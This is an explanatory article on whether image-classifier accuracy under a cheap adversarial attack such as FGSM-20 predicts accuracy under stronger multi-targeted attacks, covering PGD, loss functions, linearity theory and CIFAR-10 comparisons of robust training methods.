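# Does accuracy under a weak adversarial attack predict accuracy under a stronger one? Evidence from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences

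## What an attack measures, and what makes it weak or strong

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Researchers test classifiers on shared sets of labelled photographs such as CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 10,000 small test images, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A network that labels most of these pictures correctly can still mislabel a picture that someone has deliberately altered, even when the change is too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples and have studied them in neural networks since 2013.

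Researchers study adversarial attacks partly for security, since people who send spam or malware have a reason to fool a filter, and partly for reliability. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. Someone who looks for the fault deliberately may be much more likely to find it.

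A defence is any change to a classifier or its training intended to make such alterations less harmful. Researchers test a defence by running an attack, a computer search for harmful alterations, and measuring the percentage of images that the classifier still gets right. That percentage depends on both the classifier and the quality of the search. A search that uses little computation can miss alterations that a thorough one finds, and readers of the published figure usually cannot tell how many.

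### The attack problem

Take an image $x$ with true class $y$, which the classifier labels correctly. The network computes a score, known as a logit, for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The attacker may add a change $\delta$ to the image within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Under the maximum norm, the budget limits each pixel value separately: no value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, but all of them may move at once. The attacker succeeds if some permitted change puts a wrong class on top:

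$$\arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 255. In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defences (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), an attack may raise or lower each value by up to 8 units on CIFAR-10 (a budget of 8/255) and up to 4 on ImageNet (4/255). Changes this small should not alter the picture's true class. The leaderboard's rules also assume that the attacker knows the network completely.

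Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a named attack within the budget. Worst-case robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every permitted change. People want the worst-case figure, but in general nobody can compute it for a large network. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the permitted changes fill a box in 3,072 dimensions. Croce and colleagues note that finding the exact answer is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case.

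### Why the measured figure can only be too high

An attack that finds a harmful change to an image proves that the model is not robust on that image. A failed attack doesn't show whether no harmful change exists or the attack missed it. Robust accuracy counts both cases as correct, so under any attack it is an upper bound on worst-case robust accuracy.

Testing on more images does not remove this error. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of ordinary test error, whereas the risk measured with an attack is biased downward, because the attack often misses adversarial examples and never overcounts them. They call the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

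Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on robust accuracy by certifying that no change within the budget will make the model misclassify particular images. But according to Croce and colleagues, these certificates often badly underestimate robustness, especially when training did not involve certification. For most defences, the practical way to tighten the estimate is to run more attacks.

If an image counts as robust only when it survives every attack, adding an attack can lower robust accuracy but never raise it. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example with two test images and two attacks. Attack 1 fools the classifier only on image 1, and attack 2 only on image 2. Each attack has an error rate of 50%, so a table that reports the worse of the two also shows 50%. An attacker who tries both attacks on each image and keeps whichever works fools the classifier on both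 images, so the error rate is 100%. With $n$ images and $n$ attacks that each succeed only on a different image, the worst single attack has an error rate of $1/n$, while the combined error rate is still 100%.

Real attacks overlap much more than that. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) ran three attacks on a well-known defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured robust accuracies of 88.21%, 88.43% and 88.36%. When an image counted as robust only if it withstood all three attacks, the accuracy was 88.18%.

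### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Most of the attacks that matter here are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). A tiny change to an image usually doesn't affect whether the classifier makes a mistake, so checking for a mistake doesn't show which way to change the image. These attacks therefore maximise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that tends to rise as the classifier gets closer to a mistake.

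1. Pick a random starting point inside the box of permitted changes around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate loss with respect to the pixel values, and move the image a short way in a direction that raises the loss.
3. If the image has left the box, return it to the nearest permitted point. Under the maximum norm this means clipping each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original.
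4. If the classifier now makes a mistake, record a success and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the allotted number of steps runs out.

In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, the attack takes only the sign of the gradient, so each pixel value moves by the same amount $\alpha$ at every step:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\right)$$

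FGSM-20, the usual low-compute evaluation in 2018 and 2019, is this procedure with 20 steps. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) ran it with a step size of $\varepsilon/10$ in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. The box is $2\varepsilon$ wide, so a pixel value can cross from one side to the other only if all 20 steps go in the same direction.

The strength of a PGD attack depends on the number of steps, the number of restarts, the step size, the optimiser and the surrogate loss. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check whether an attack has converged. If the attack then succeeds more often, it had not converged at the original number. At a budget of 8/255, they expect attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, though they also cite a case that needed a million.

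A restart runs the attack again from another random point. Using several restarts is a simple way of combining attacks, since only one run needs to succeed. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much better solutions. This was reasonable on that evidence, but Gowal and colleagues later found CIFAR-10 images on which many restarts of ordinary PGD failed and a search with a different loss succeeded.

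The choices of step size and optimiser are linked. Qin and colleagues preferred Adam, an optimiser that scales each pixel's movement by its past gradients, as did Gowal and colleagues. Both groups cut the step size tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters. Gowal and colleagues found the common signed-gradient settings suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tried over a year. But they also found networks on which the sign function worked better than Adam, so no one setting is best for every network.

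How much the settings matter also depends on how the classifier was made robust. In adversarial training, developers attack the training images afresh at each stage and train the network on the altered versions. They look for network weights $\theta$ that minimise the average of $\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, where the inner maximum is the problem the attack tries to solve. If the training attack is too weak, the network can learn to defeat that attack without becoming robust. One way this happens is gradient masking (or gradient obfuscation), in which harmful changes exist but the gradients do not lead to them, for instance because the loss surface around each image has become jagged. Carlini and colleagues treat it as strong evidence of masking when a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one.

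### Loss functions and kinds of attack

Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $C$ for the number of classes. The attacker tries to make one of these quantities as large as possible:

- cross-entropy loss: $-z_y + \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{z_i}$
- margin loss: $-z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$
- single-target loss for a wrong class $t$: $-z_y + z_t$

Suppose a three-class network gives the true class a score of 4 and the wrong classes scores of 3 and 1. The cross-entropy loss is then about 0.35, and the margin loss is −1. A single-target loss is the negative of the logit margin (true score minus competing score), so the two single-target losses are −1 and −3. The classifier makes a mistake as soon as either single-target loss rises above zero.

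Cross-entropy loss has no single threshold that separates correct predictions from wrong ones. The network's probability for the true class is $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the loss. If $L$ is below about 0.69, the true class has more than half the probability, so the prediction must be correct. With ten classes, if $L$ is above about 2.30, the true class has less than a tenth of the probability, so another class must have a higher probability and the prediction is wrong. Between these values the prediction can be correct or wrong, so two runs can end at the same loss even though only one has fooled the classifier. Similar final losses over many restarts are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

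An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, and it maximises a single loss for all of them, either cross-entropy or margin. The margin loss uses the wrong class that currently has the highest score. The search may therefore move towards a class that cannot overtake the true one anywhere in the box, and miss a class that started with a lower score but could have overtaken it in another corner.

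A multi-targeted attack guards against this by running a separate search for each wrong class, and it succeeds if any search causes a mistake. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced the method under that name, proved that it finds the worst case when the network behaves linearly inside the box. On less linear networks, it can be weaker than ordinary PGD. The 88.21% on MNIST came from PGD, and the 88.43% came from multi-targeted search with the same number of gradient evaluations.

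A random-targeted attack picks one wrong class at random and tries to make the classifier output that class. For this attack, Qin and colleagues report how often the classifier outputs exactly the chosen class, rather than robust accuracy. A classifier can resist being pushed from "bobsled" to a class picked at random from the other 999 and still be easy to push to a similar class.

### What each attack costs

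An attack's computation can be measured in gradient evaluations, each of which is one forward and one backward pass through the network. The settings below are from Qin and colleagues, with FGSM-20 counted as a single run, and the products are calculated from those settings.

| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Target classes | Gradient evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-20 | 20 | 1 | none | 20 |
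| Untargeted | 200 | 20 | none | 4,000 |
| Random-targeted | 200 | 20 | 1 | 4,000 |
| Multi-targeted, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 20 | 9 | 36,000 |
| Multi-targeted, ImageNet | 200 | 20 | 999 | 3,996,000 |

These counts are maximums, because the search can stop at the first success. The multi-targeted attack on CIFAR-10 may still take 1,800 times as many gradient steps as FGSM-20. Targeting only the two highest-scoring wrong classes lowers the maximum to 8,000 steps. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues left the attack out because it could take several days on 50 GPUs. A fair test of the loss function also has to hold computation constant, so Gowal and colleagues gave ordinary PGD 180 restarts whenever the multi-targeted attack had 20 for each of nine classes.

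The amount of computation an attack needs still affects how researchers evaluate defences. AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, has been the standard evaluation since 2020. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) counts forward and backward passes separately and reports that AutoAttack needs up to 7,566 passes, roughly a tenth of what 36,000 gradient evaluations require. That is still too much for some researchers. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results from a version that runs 40 steps instead of the default 100 and omits one of the four attacks.

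### A better search is not a bigger budget

An attacker can also lower a classifier's accuracy by making larger changes. Carlini and colleagues observe that with a budget of half the pixel range, the attacker can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Qin and colleagues found that with a budget of 16/255, an attack on an ImageNet photograph of a bobsled removed the kerb beside the track.

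Changing the budget changes what an attack measures and can reorder defences for reasons unrelated to weak attacks. When Scionis and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ under the maximum norm, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the AutoAttack ranking. One model's robustness may fall faster than another's as $\varepsilon$ grows.

A better search within the same perturbation budget does not change the true worst-case accuracy, only the attack's estimate of it. Showing whether a weak attack is misleading therefore requires comparing it with a stronger one at the same budget. Extra computation is not an unfair advantage for the attacker. Carlini and colleagues argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

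### Three senses of "predict"

The drop is a defence's accuracy under the weak attack minus its accuracy under the strong attack, in percentage points. Accuracy under the weak attack might predict the level of accuracy under the strong one, how the defences rank under it, or which defences will drop most. The three models below and both sets of their results under the strong attack are invented.

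| Invented model | Weak attack | Strong attack, even drops | Strong attack, uneven drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 48% |
| B | 55% | 45% | 52% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 46% |

When the drops are even, the weak attack overstates every model's accuracy by ten points but ranks the models correctly. That is enough for choosing the best model, and anyone who knows the usual drop can subtract it to estimate accuracy under the stronger attack. When the drops are uneven, the weak attack's figure is nearly right for B but far too high for A, and choosing A loses four points of robust accuracy.

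Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. Spearman's coefficient is $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. It is 1 for the even drops and 0.5 for the uneven ones, where A and B swap places. When many defences of very different quality are ranked, the coefficient can be high even if the top few, which people usually want to compare, are in the wrong order.

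A model's accuracy under a weak attack equals its accuracy under a stronger one plus the drop between them. A model may therefore score highest under the weak attack because it is robust or because that attack fails on it for some other reason. If strong-attack accuracy and the size of the drop are unrelated across a group of models, those with the highest weak-attack accuracy will, on average, have larger drops, so choosing the best model by a weak attack partly selects for overestimated robustness. Identifying which model in a particular table is overestimated requires more evidence than its weak-attack accuracy, such as whether the attack was still making progress when it ran out of steps.

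## Theory: when a cheap attack finds the worst case

For a single image, an attack that uses little compute correctly determines whether any permitted change causes a misclassification if it meets two conditions. It must maximise its loss over the box of permitted changes, and the point it finds must be misclassified whenever the box contains a misclassified point. Linear models are simple enough that we can determine exactly when each condition fails.

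### An example with one input value

Gowal and colleagues start with a classifier that has three classes and an input made of a single number. Class 0 is the true class. The class scores are straight-line functions of the input, so the single-target losses $L_1 = z_1 - z_0$ and $L_2 = z_2 - z_0$ are straight lines as well. The following invented numbers reproduce the situation, with a budget of 1:

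$$L_1(\delta) = -1 + 0.8\,\delta, \qquad L_2(\delta) = -1 - 1.5\,\delta$$

With no change to the input, both losses are −1 and the classifier is correct. $L_1$ rises to the right but reaches only −0.2 at the edge of the budget, so the attacker cannot make class 1 win. $L_2$ rises to the left and passes zero at a perturbation of about −0.67, so class 2 wins near the left edge.

An untargeted attack on the margin loss climbs whichever line is higher. $L_1$ is higher to the right of the original input and $L_2$ is higher to the left, so the loss is V-shaped. A run that starts on the right climbs to the right edge and stays there, because every small move back lowers the loss. A run that starts on the left finds the mistake. With a random starting point, each run has a 50% chance of success, so at least one of two runs succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$. A multi-targeted attack uses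 one of its two runs for each wrong class. The run for class 2 climbs $L_2$, which rises to the left from every starting point, so the attack always succeeds.

Extra steps would not have helped the untargeted attack, since a run at the right edge has already converged. Extra restarts do help. In a harder version of the example, the untargeted attack with two restarts succeeds only 25% of the time, or about 13% per run. With twenty restarts, it would fail about 6% of the time.

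On real images, restarts are likely to help less. Suppose a single-target loss is linear in the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, and moving any one value by the full $\varepsilon$ changes the loss by one unit. The best permitted change then raises the loss by 3,072 units. A random starting point moves some values the right way and others the wrong way, so the effects mostly cancel. The typical change (one standard deviation) is $\sqrt{3072/3} = 32$ units, about 1% of the maximum. A random start will therefore seldom change which wrong class is ahead, although this percentage is higher if a few pixels matter much more than the rest. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) cites earlier work that similarly suggests random starting points may have nearly identical class scores, so many restarts give similar results.

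### A million random classifiers

To see how often this happens, Gowal and colleagues drew a million random linear classifiers with one input value. They picked all weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, set the input to zero and the budget to 1, and took the highest-scoring class at zero as the true one. With three classes, untargeted PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that an attacker could get misclassified, and multi-targeted search succeeds on all of them.

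Untargeted PGD failed only on inputs with one reachable wrong class, meaning one that some permitted change could make the model predict. It succeeded on 92.39% of those inputs. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable. If they are reachable at opposite edges, a run finds a mistake in either direction. If they are reachable at the same edge, both losses rise towards that edge and every run ends there. A run can fail only when an unreachable wrong class draws it away from a reachable one.

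When the simulation had more than three classes, untargeted PGD again did worse as the number of reachable classes fell. Gowal and colleagues point out that good classifiers typically have few reachable classes. If this carries over to real networks, a weak attack could miss a larger share of the vulnerable images on a better model. The drop in accuracy under a stronger attack also depends on how many images are vulnerable. If 60% of one model's images are vulnerable and the weak attack misses 4% of them, the measured robust accuracy is 2.4 points too high. If 40% of a better model's images are vulnerable and the attack misses 8% of them, it is 3.2 points too high. We can't tell from random classifiers with one input whether real networks behave like this, but the simulation does show that there is no reason to expect equal drops.

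### Why one search per wrong class is enough

Gowal and colleagues prove that multi-targeted search is optimal, assuming that the class scores are linear functions of the pixel values throughout the permitted set and that the set is convex, meaning the straight line between any two permitted images stays inside it. Under these assumptions, with $C$ classes, $C-1$ searches find a misclassified image if one exists, provided each search runs until it converges.

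1. The classifier makes a mistake exactly when some wrong class $t$ outscores the true class, so that $L_t = z_t - z_y$ is positive. The permitted set therefore contains a mistake exactly when the highest value of at least one $L_t$ in the set is positive.
2. Each $L_t$ is the difference of two linear functions, so it is linear too.
3. Suppose the search for class $t$ has stopped at image $a$, although another permitted image $b$ has a higher $L_t$. The line from $a$ to $b$ lies inside the set, and $L_t$ rises steadily along it. A small step towards $b$ would have raised the loss, so the search had no reason to stop at $a$. It can only stop at the highest value.
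4. The $C-1$ searches therefore return the highest value of every $L_t$. If one of these values is positive, the attack has found a mistake. If none is, no permitted change causes one.

The box of changes permitted under the maximum norm is convex, and it stays convex when pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255. On a linear model, the best image for the attacker has every pixel value at one end of its permitted range, and the sign of the gradient shows which end. Every step goes in the same direction, so a short search with the step count and step size of FGSM-20 reaches that image from any starting point, if the attack runs once for each wrong class.

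Step 2 of the proof fails for the margin loss. The maximum of several linear functions is convex but usually not linear, like the V in the example, and a convex function can have separate peaks at different corners of the box.

Step 1 does not depend on linearity at all. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, prove that for any classifier the attacker can split the problem by class without losing anything:

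$$\max_{\delta}\,\max_{t \neq y} L_t(\delta) = \max_{t \neq y}\,\max_{\delta} L_t(\delta)$$

They contrast this with the theorem of Gowal and colleagues, which covers only linear functions. But the equation holds for the true maximum of each $L_t$, and a gradient search is not guaranteed to find that maximum on a deep network. In the older theorem, linearity guarantees that it will. Some evidence suggests that the missing guarantee matters little on robustly trained networks. With 30 steps and one restart, the per-class attack of Robey and colleagues came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine CIFAR-10 models.

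### When the theorem fails

If the permitted set is not convex, a targeted search can get stuck at an image when every nearby permitted image has a lower loss, even if one across a gap in the set has a higher loss. Gowal and colleagues constructed two such cases with two input values, three classes and linear scores. In one, untargeted search reaches the worst case from more starting points than multi-targeted search does. In the other, where the input is shifted slightly, multi-targeted search reaches it from more.

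The usual box of allowed pixel changes is convex, but the set of scores that a deep network can produce from images in the box may be far from convex. Gowal and colleagues argue that their guarantee still holds if this set of scores is convex, but convexity is not enough. If a score rises, dips and rises again as one pixel value increases, its values still form an unbroken interval, which is convex, yet a gradient search can get trapped at the top of the first rise. The theorem itself still holds because it assumes linear scores, which cannot rise and dip in this way.

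On the MNIST defence from the previous section, untargeted search did better, by 22 of the 10,000 test images. Gowal and colleagues suspected that this network was too far from linear, and compared it with two others they trained themselves. They judged linearity by computing the gradients of the class scores at 100 random points around each of ten test images. A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so the more the gradients vary, the less linear the network is. The smallest network was the most linear of the three.

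| MNIST network | Untargeted, 180 restarts | Multi-targeted, 20 restarts per class | Multi-targeted, 180 restarts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal and colleagues, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal and colleagues, smaller | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

The first two attacks use the same amount of computation. Of these, untargeted search was stronger on the two larger, less linear networks, and multi-targeted search was stronger on the small one. With nine times the computation, multi-targeted search roughly matched untargeted search on the larger networks. This fits the theory, because on a bumpy loss surface each search needs many restarts, and dividing them among nine classes leaves too few for each. However, the evidence covers only three networks, and the small one differs from the others in size and accuracy as well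 as linearity.

### Cross-entropy can favour a correct answer

If the box contains a misclassified input, the point where the margin loss is highest is also misclassified, so an attack that maximizes this loss can miss the error only if its search fails to find the maximum. Cross-entropy, the loss that FGSM-20 uses, doesn't guarantee this, because its highest point can be correctly classified even when the box contains a misclassified input.

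Robey and colleagues show this with two possible outputs of a ten-class classifier. Suppose one altered image gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09, and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The classifier is still right, and the cross-entropy is about 2.21. Another altered image gives the true class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The classifier is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is about 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy perfectly will produce the first image and fail. The gap grows with the number of classes, because the true class can have the highest probability at a smaller value. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same example to argue that this kind of attack maximises the wrong objective.

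This can happen even when the class scores are linear. In a second example from Robey and colleagues, the input has two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The score is $-x_2$ for the true class, and $-x_1$ and $x_1$ for the two wrong classes. The input starts at (0, −1), where the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the attacker may move it up to 0.8 in any direction.

- Maximising cross-entropy takes the input to (0, −0.2). The scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, and the classifier is still right.
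- Searching for the third class takes it to about (0.57, −0.43). The scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier is wrong.

The cross-entropy is 0.97 at the first point and 0.92 at the second. The loss has no other peak within the budget, so restarts don't help if each run continues until it converges. A run might still pass through a misclassified point as the loss rises, which is one reason to check for success at every step.

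This example limits the straight-line distance, but the same thing can happen under the maximum norm. Suppose an input has one value, and the two single-target losses are both −0.3 at the right edge of the budget and are 0.1 and −5 at the left edge. Only the left edge is misclassified, but the cross-entropy is about 0.75 there and 0.91 at the right edge. It is higher on the right because two wrong classes both score fairly close to the correct class, and cross-entropy adds up their contributions.

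In practice, which loss is better depends on the defence. When *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* compared them on 15 CIFAR-10 defences, the margin loss gave the lower robust accuracy on 13 and cross-entropy on 2.

### How far one gradient step can fall short

Real networks are never exactly linear, so it helps to know what happens when they are nearly linear. Qin and colleagues define a local linearity measure for this purpose. The gradient at the original image predicts that a change $\delta$ will alter the loss $\ell$ by $\delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x)$. The measure, $\gamma$, is the largest error in that prediction for any change within the budget:

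$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x)\,\right|$$

The true change in the loss is the predicted change plus the error. The error is never larger than $\gamma$, which gives the bound that Qin and colleagues prove:

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \le |\delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

An attacker can therefore raise the loss a lot only if the gradient is large or the loss surface is strongly curved. Qin and colleagues use this to train robust networks by penalising both terms.

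The definition of $\gamma$ implies a bound on how close a one-step attack comes to the worst case, which their paper does not give. Let $\delta_1 = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(x)$, the single step with the largest predicted increase in loss, and let $\delta^*$ be the permitted change with the highest true loss.

1. The true loss at $\delta^*$ is at most its predicted loss plus $\gamma$.
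2. The predicted loss at $\delta^*$ is no higher than the predicted loss at $\delta_1$, because no permitted change has a higher prediction than $\delta_1$.
3. The predicted loss at $\delta_1$ is at most its true loss plus $\gamma$.

Together these give

$$\ell(x+\delta^*) \le \ell(x+\delta_1) + 2\gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

No attack can raise the loss more than $2\gamma$ above what one gradient step achieves. If $\gamma$ is zero, one step finds the worst loss, as Qin and colleagues note for a completely linear surface. They measured $\gamma$ at around 0.1 on some CIFAR-10 networks and around 10 on others, depending on the attack used in training. When $\gamma$ is around 0.1, one step gets within about 0.2 of the worst loss. When it is around 10, the bound is about 20, which is almost useless because a loss of 20 already means the true class has a probability of about two in a billion.

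In principle the bound can prove that an image is safe. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 and the cross-entropy after one step is below 0.49, no permitted change can raise it to 0.69, the threshold below which the prediction must be correct. But $\gamma$ is itself a maximum over the box, and Qin and colleagues estimate it with 50 steps of PGD. If that search misses the worst point, the estimate is too low. A jagged loss surface could therefore make a network look smoother than it is, just as it can make it look more robust.

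The same argument works for any loss that has a gradient at the original image, including each single-target loss. If $\gamma_t$ is the measure computed on $L_t$, one step aimed at class $t$ comes within $2\gamma_t$ of the highest value of $L_t$. The image is safe if every $L_t$ is below $-2\gamma_t$ after the step aimed at class $t$. When all the $\gamma_t$ are zero, this becomes the theorem about linear scores, so the guarantee for multi-targeted search weakens gradually as a network becomes less linear.

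### Linear scores do not make cross-entropy linear

A network can have small values of $\gamma_t$ and still have a larger $\gamma$ for cross-entropy, which passes the class scores through exponentials and a logarithm. Qin and colleagues work out the curvature that remains when the scores themselves are linear. Let $p$ be the class probabilities and $\Delta z$ the change in the scores. The second-order part of the change in the loss is then

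$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta z^\top \left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\right) \Delta z$$

This is half the variance of the score changes, with each class weighted by its probability. It is zero only if all the scores change by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so any attack that makes progress has to move in a direction in which the cross-entropy curves.

Qin and colleagues also show that, if this approximation's error is negligible, the predicted change in cross-entropy is at most $\sqrt{2\gamma/p_y}$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $p_y = 0.5$, the limit is about 0.63. When $\gamma$ is very small, the cross-entropy is therefore almost flat within the budget, and the network's probability for the true class barely changes.

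Most networks that an attacker can fool fall between these extremes. Their scores may be close to linear, but their cross-entropy is curved. On such a network, an untargeted attack can increase the loss smoothly and converge, yet still miss a mistake that a multi-targeted attack finds. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss does not solve this, as the V-shaped example shows.

Accuracy can be lower under multi-targeted attacks than under untargeted ones even without gradient obfuscation. The three-class example has perfectly linear scores and no obfuscation, yet untargeted search still fails on it a quarter of the time. Qin and colleagues suggest that the drop in accuracy on adversarially trained networks could be a sign of obfuscation. That is possible, but showing it requires other evidence, such as a large $\gamma_t$ for the class that the untargeted attack missed.

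### Two causes of a drop

A weak attack can miss a mistake because it optimises too little. The run ends before the loss stops rising, or it gets stuck at a local maximum that more restarts would avoid. The attack can also target the wrong class, and the run may then converge in a part of the box where the classifier is right. More computation reliably fixes only the first problem. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, similarly distinguish attacks that have not converged from attacks trapped in a bad local optimum. They recommend more or larger steps for the former and a different loss for the latter.

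A comparison should add steps or restarts with the loss fixed to measure the effect of too little optimisation, and change the targets with the computation fixed to measure the effect of pursuing the wrong class. Going from FGSM-20 to a long untargeted attack on the margin loss changes the steps, restarts and loss at once, so both causes can contribute to the drop in accuracy.

It is also harder to detect that an attack is pursuing the wrong class. Pintor and colleagues check for unfinished optimisation by testing whether the loss was still improving in the last ten steps, and for a bad local optimum by removing the budget and testing whether the attack still fails. In the three-class example, an untargeted run that moves right passes both checks. Its loss stops rising at the right edge, and without a budget it would continue to 1.25, where class 1 overtakes the true class. The mistake on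 the left only shows up when an attack targets class 2.

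## Controlled comparisons on CIFAR-10

In theory, accuracy can drop under a stronger attack because the weaker one optimised too little or pursued the wrong class, and the size of the drop may differ between networks. Three papers from 2019 measured this drop on CIFAR-10 by running the same attacks, at the same budget, on networks that differ mainly in their training. All three papers came from DeepMind and share several authors, so they are not independent checks on one another. However, their lowest accuracy figures have held up. For four of the networks, the AutoAttack results in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) are within 0.3 points of the multi-targeted ones.

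### Twelve networks under three attacks

Qin and colleagues compared four ways of training a robust network:

- Adversarial training, as described earlier, trains the network on attacked images.
- TRADES, introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The penalty grows with how far an attack can shift the network's predicted probabilities, whatever the true label is.
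- CURE penalises the curvature of the loss surface. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, proposed it after finding that adversarial training makes the surface much flatter.
- Local linearity regularisation, which Qin and colleagues introduced, penalises the local linearity measure $\gamma$ and the size of the change in loss that the gradient predicts.

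They tested ten networks of their own and two published ones on all 10,000 test images, with a budget of 8/255. Their own are wide residual networks, a common design for CIFAR-10, with 28 or 40 layers. Most use softplus, a smooth version of the standard ReLU activation function, because local linearity regularisation needs a smooth loss.

| Training | Layers | No attack | FGSM-20 | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
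|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, published | 28 | 87.25% | 48.89% | 45.92% | 44.54% |
| CURE, published | 28 | 80.76% | 39.76% | 38.87% | 37.57% |
| Adversarial, softplus | 28 | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE, softplus | 28 | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| TRADES, softplus | 28 | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| Local linearity, softplus | 28 | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |
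| Adversarial, ReLU | 40 | 85.58% | 56.32% | 52.34% | 46.89% |
| TRADES, ReLU | 40 | 86.25% | 53.38% | 51.76% | 50.84% |
| Adversarial, softplus | 40 | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE, softplus | 40 | 84.45% | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES, softplus | 40 | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| Local linearity, softplus | 40 | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Among the 40-layer softplus networks, adversarial training has the highest accuracy under FGSM-20, at 57.94%, followed by local linearity at 56.44% and TRADES at 53.03%. Under the multi-targeted attack, adversarial training falls to 49.79%, while local linearity keeps 52.81% and TRADES 50.53%. Choosing the network with the best FGSM-20 accuracy would therefore have given the lowest accuracy of the three under the multi-targeted attack, 3 points below local linearity.

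A long untargeted attack would have led to the same mistake. It uses up to 200 times as many gradient evaluations as FGSM-20, but adversarial training still has higher accuracy under it, at 55.26% against 54.95% for local linearity.

### How well FGSM-20 ranks the networks

The eight networks with the highest accuracy under FGSM-20 are also the best eight under the multi-targeted attack, but in a very different order.

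| Network | Rank, FGSM-20 | Rank, multi-targeted | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, softplus, 40 layers | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Adversarial, softplus, 28 layers | 2 | 7 | 25 |
| Local linearity, 40 layers | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Adversarial, ReLU, 40 layers | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Local linearity, 28 layers | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| TRADES, ReLU, 40 layers | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| TRADES, softplus, 40 layers | 7 | 4 | 9 |
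| TRADES, softplus, 28 layers | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 92, so the rank correlation among these eight is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 92}{8 \times 63} \approx -0.10$$

The other four networks add only 2 to the sum, which makes the rank correlation over all twelve

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 94}{12 \times 143} \approx 0.67$$

The higher figure is mostly due to the four weakest networks, which rank lowest under both attacks. FGSM-20 separates good networks from poor ones here, but it ranks the good ones no better than chance.

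The coefficient of −0.10 is imprecise. Eight networks in random order would often give a coefficient 0.4 or more from zero. Some of the gaps between networks are also tiny. Under the multi-targeted attack, the 40-layer adversarially trained softplus network is only 0.31 points, or 31 images, ahead of the 28-layer TRADES network. If those two swapped ranks, the coefficient would be −0.26.

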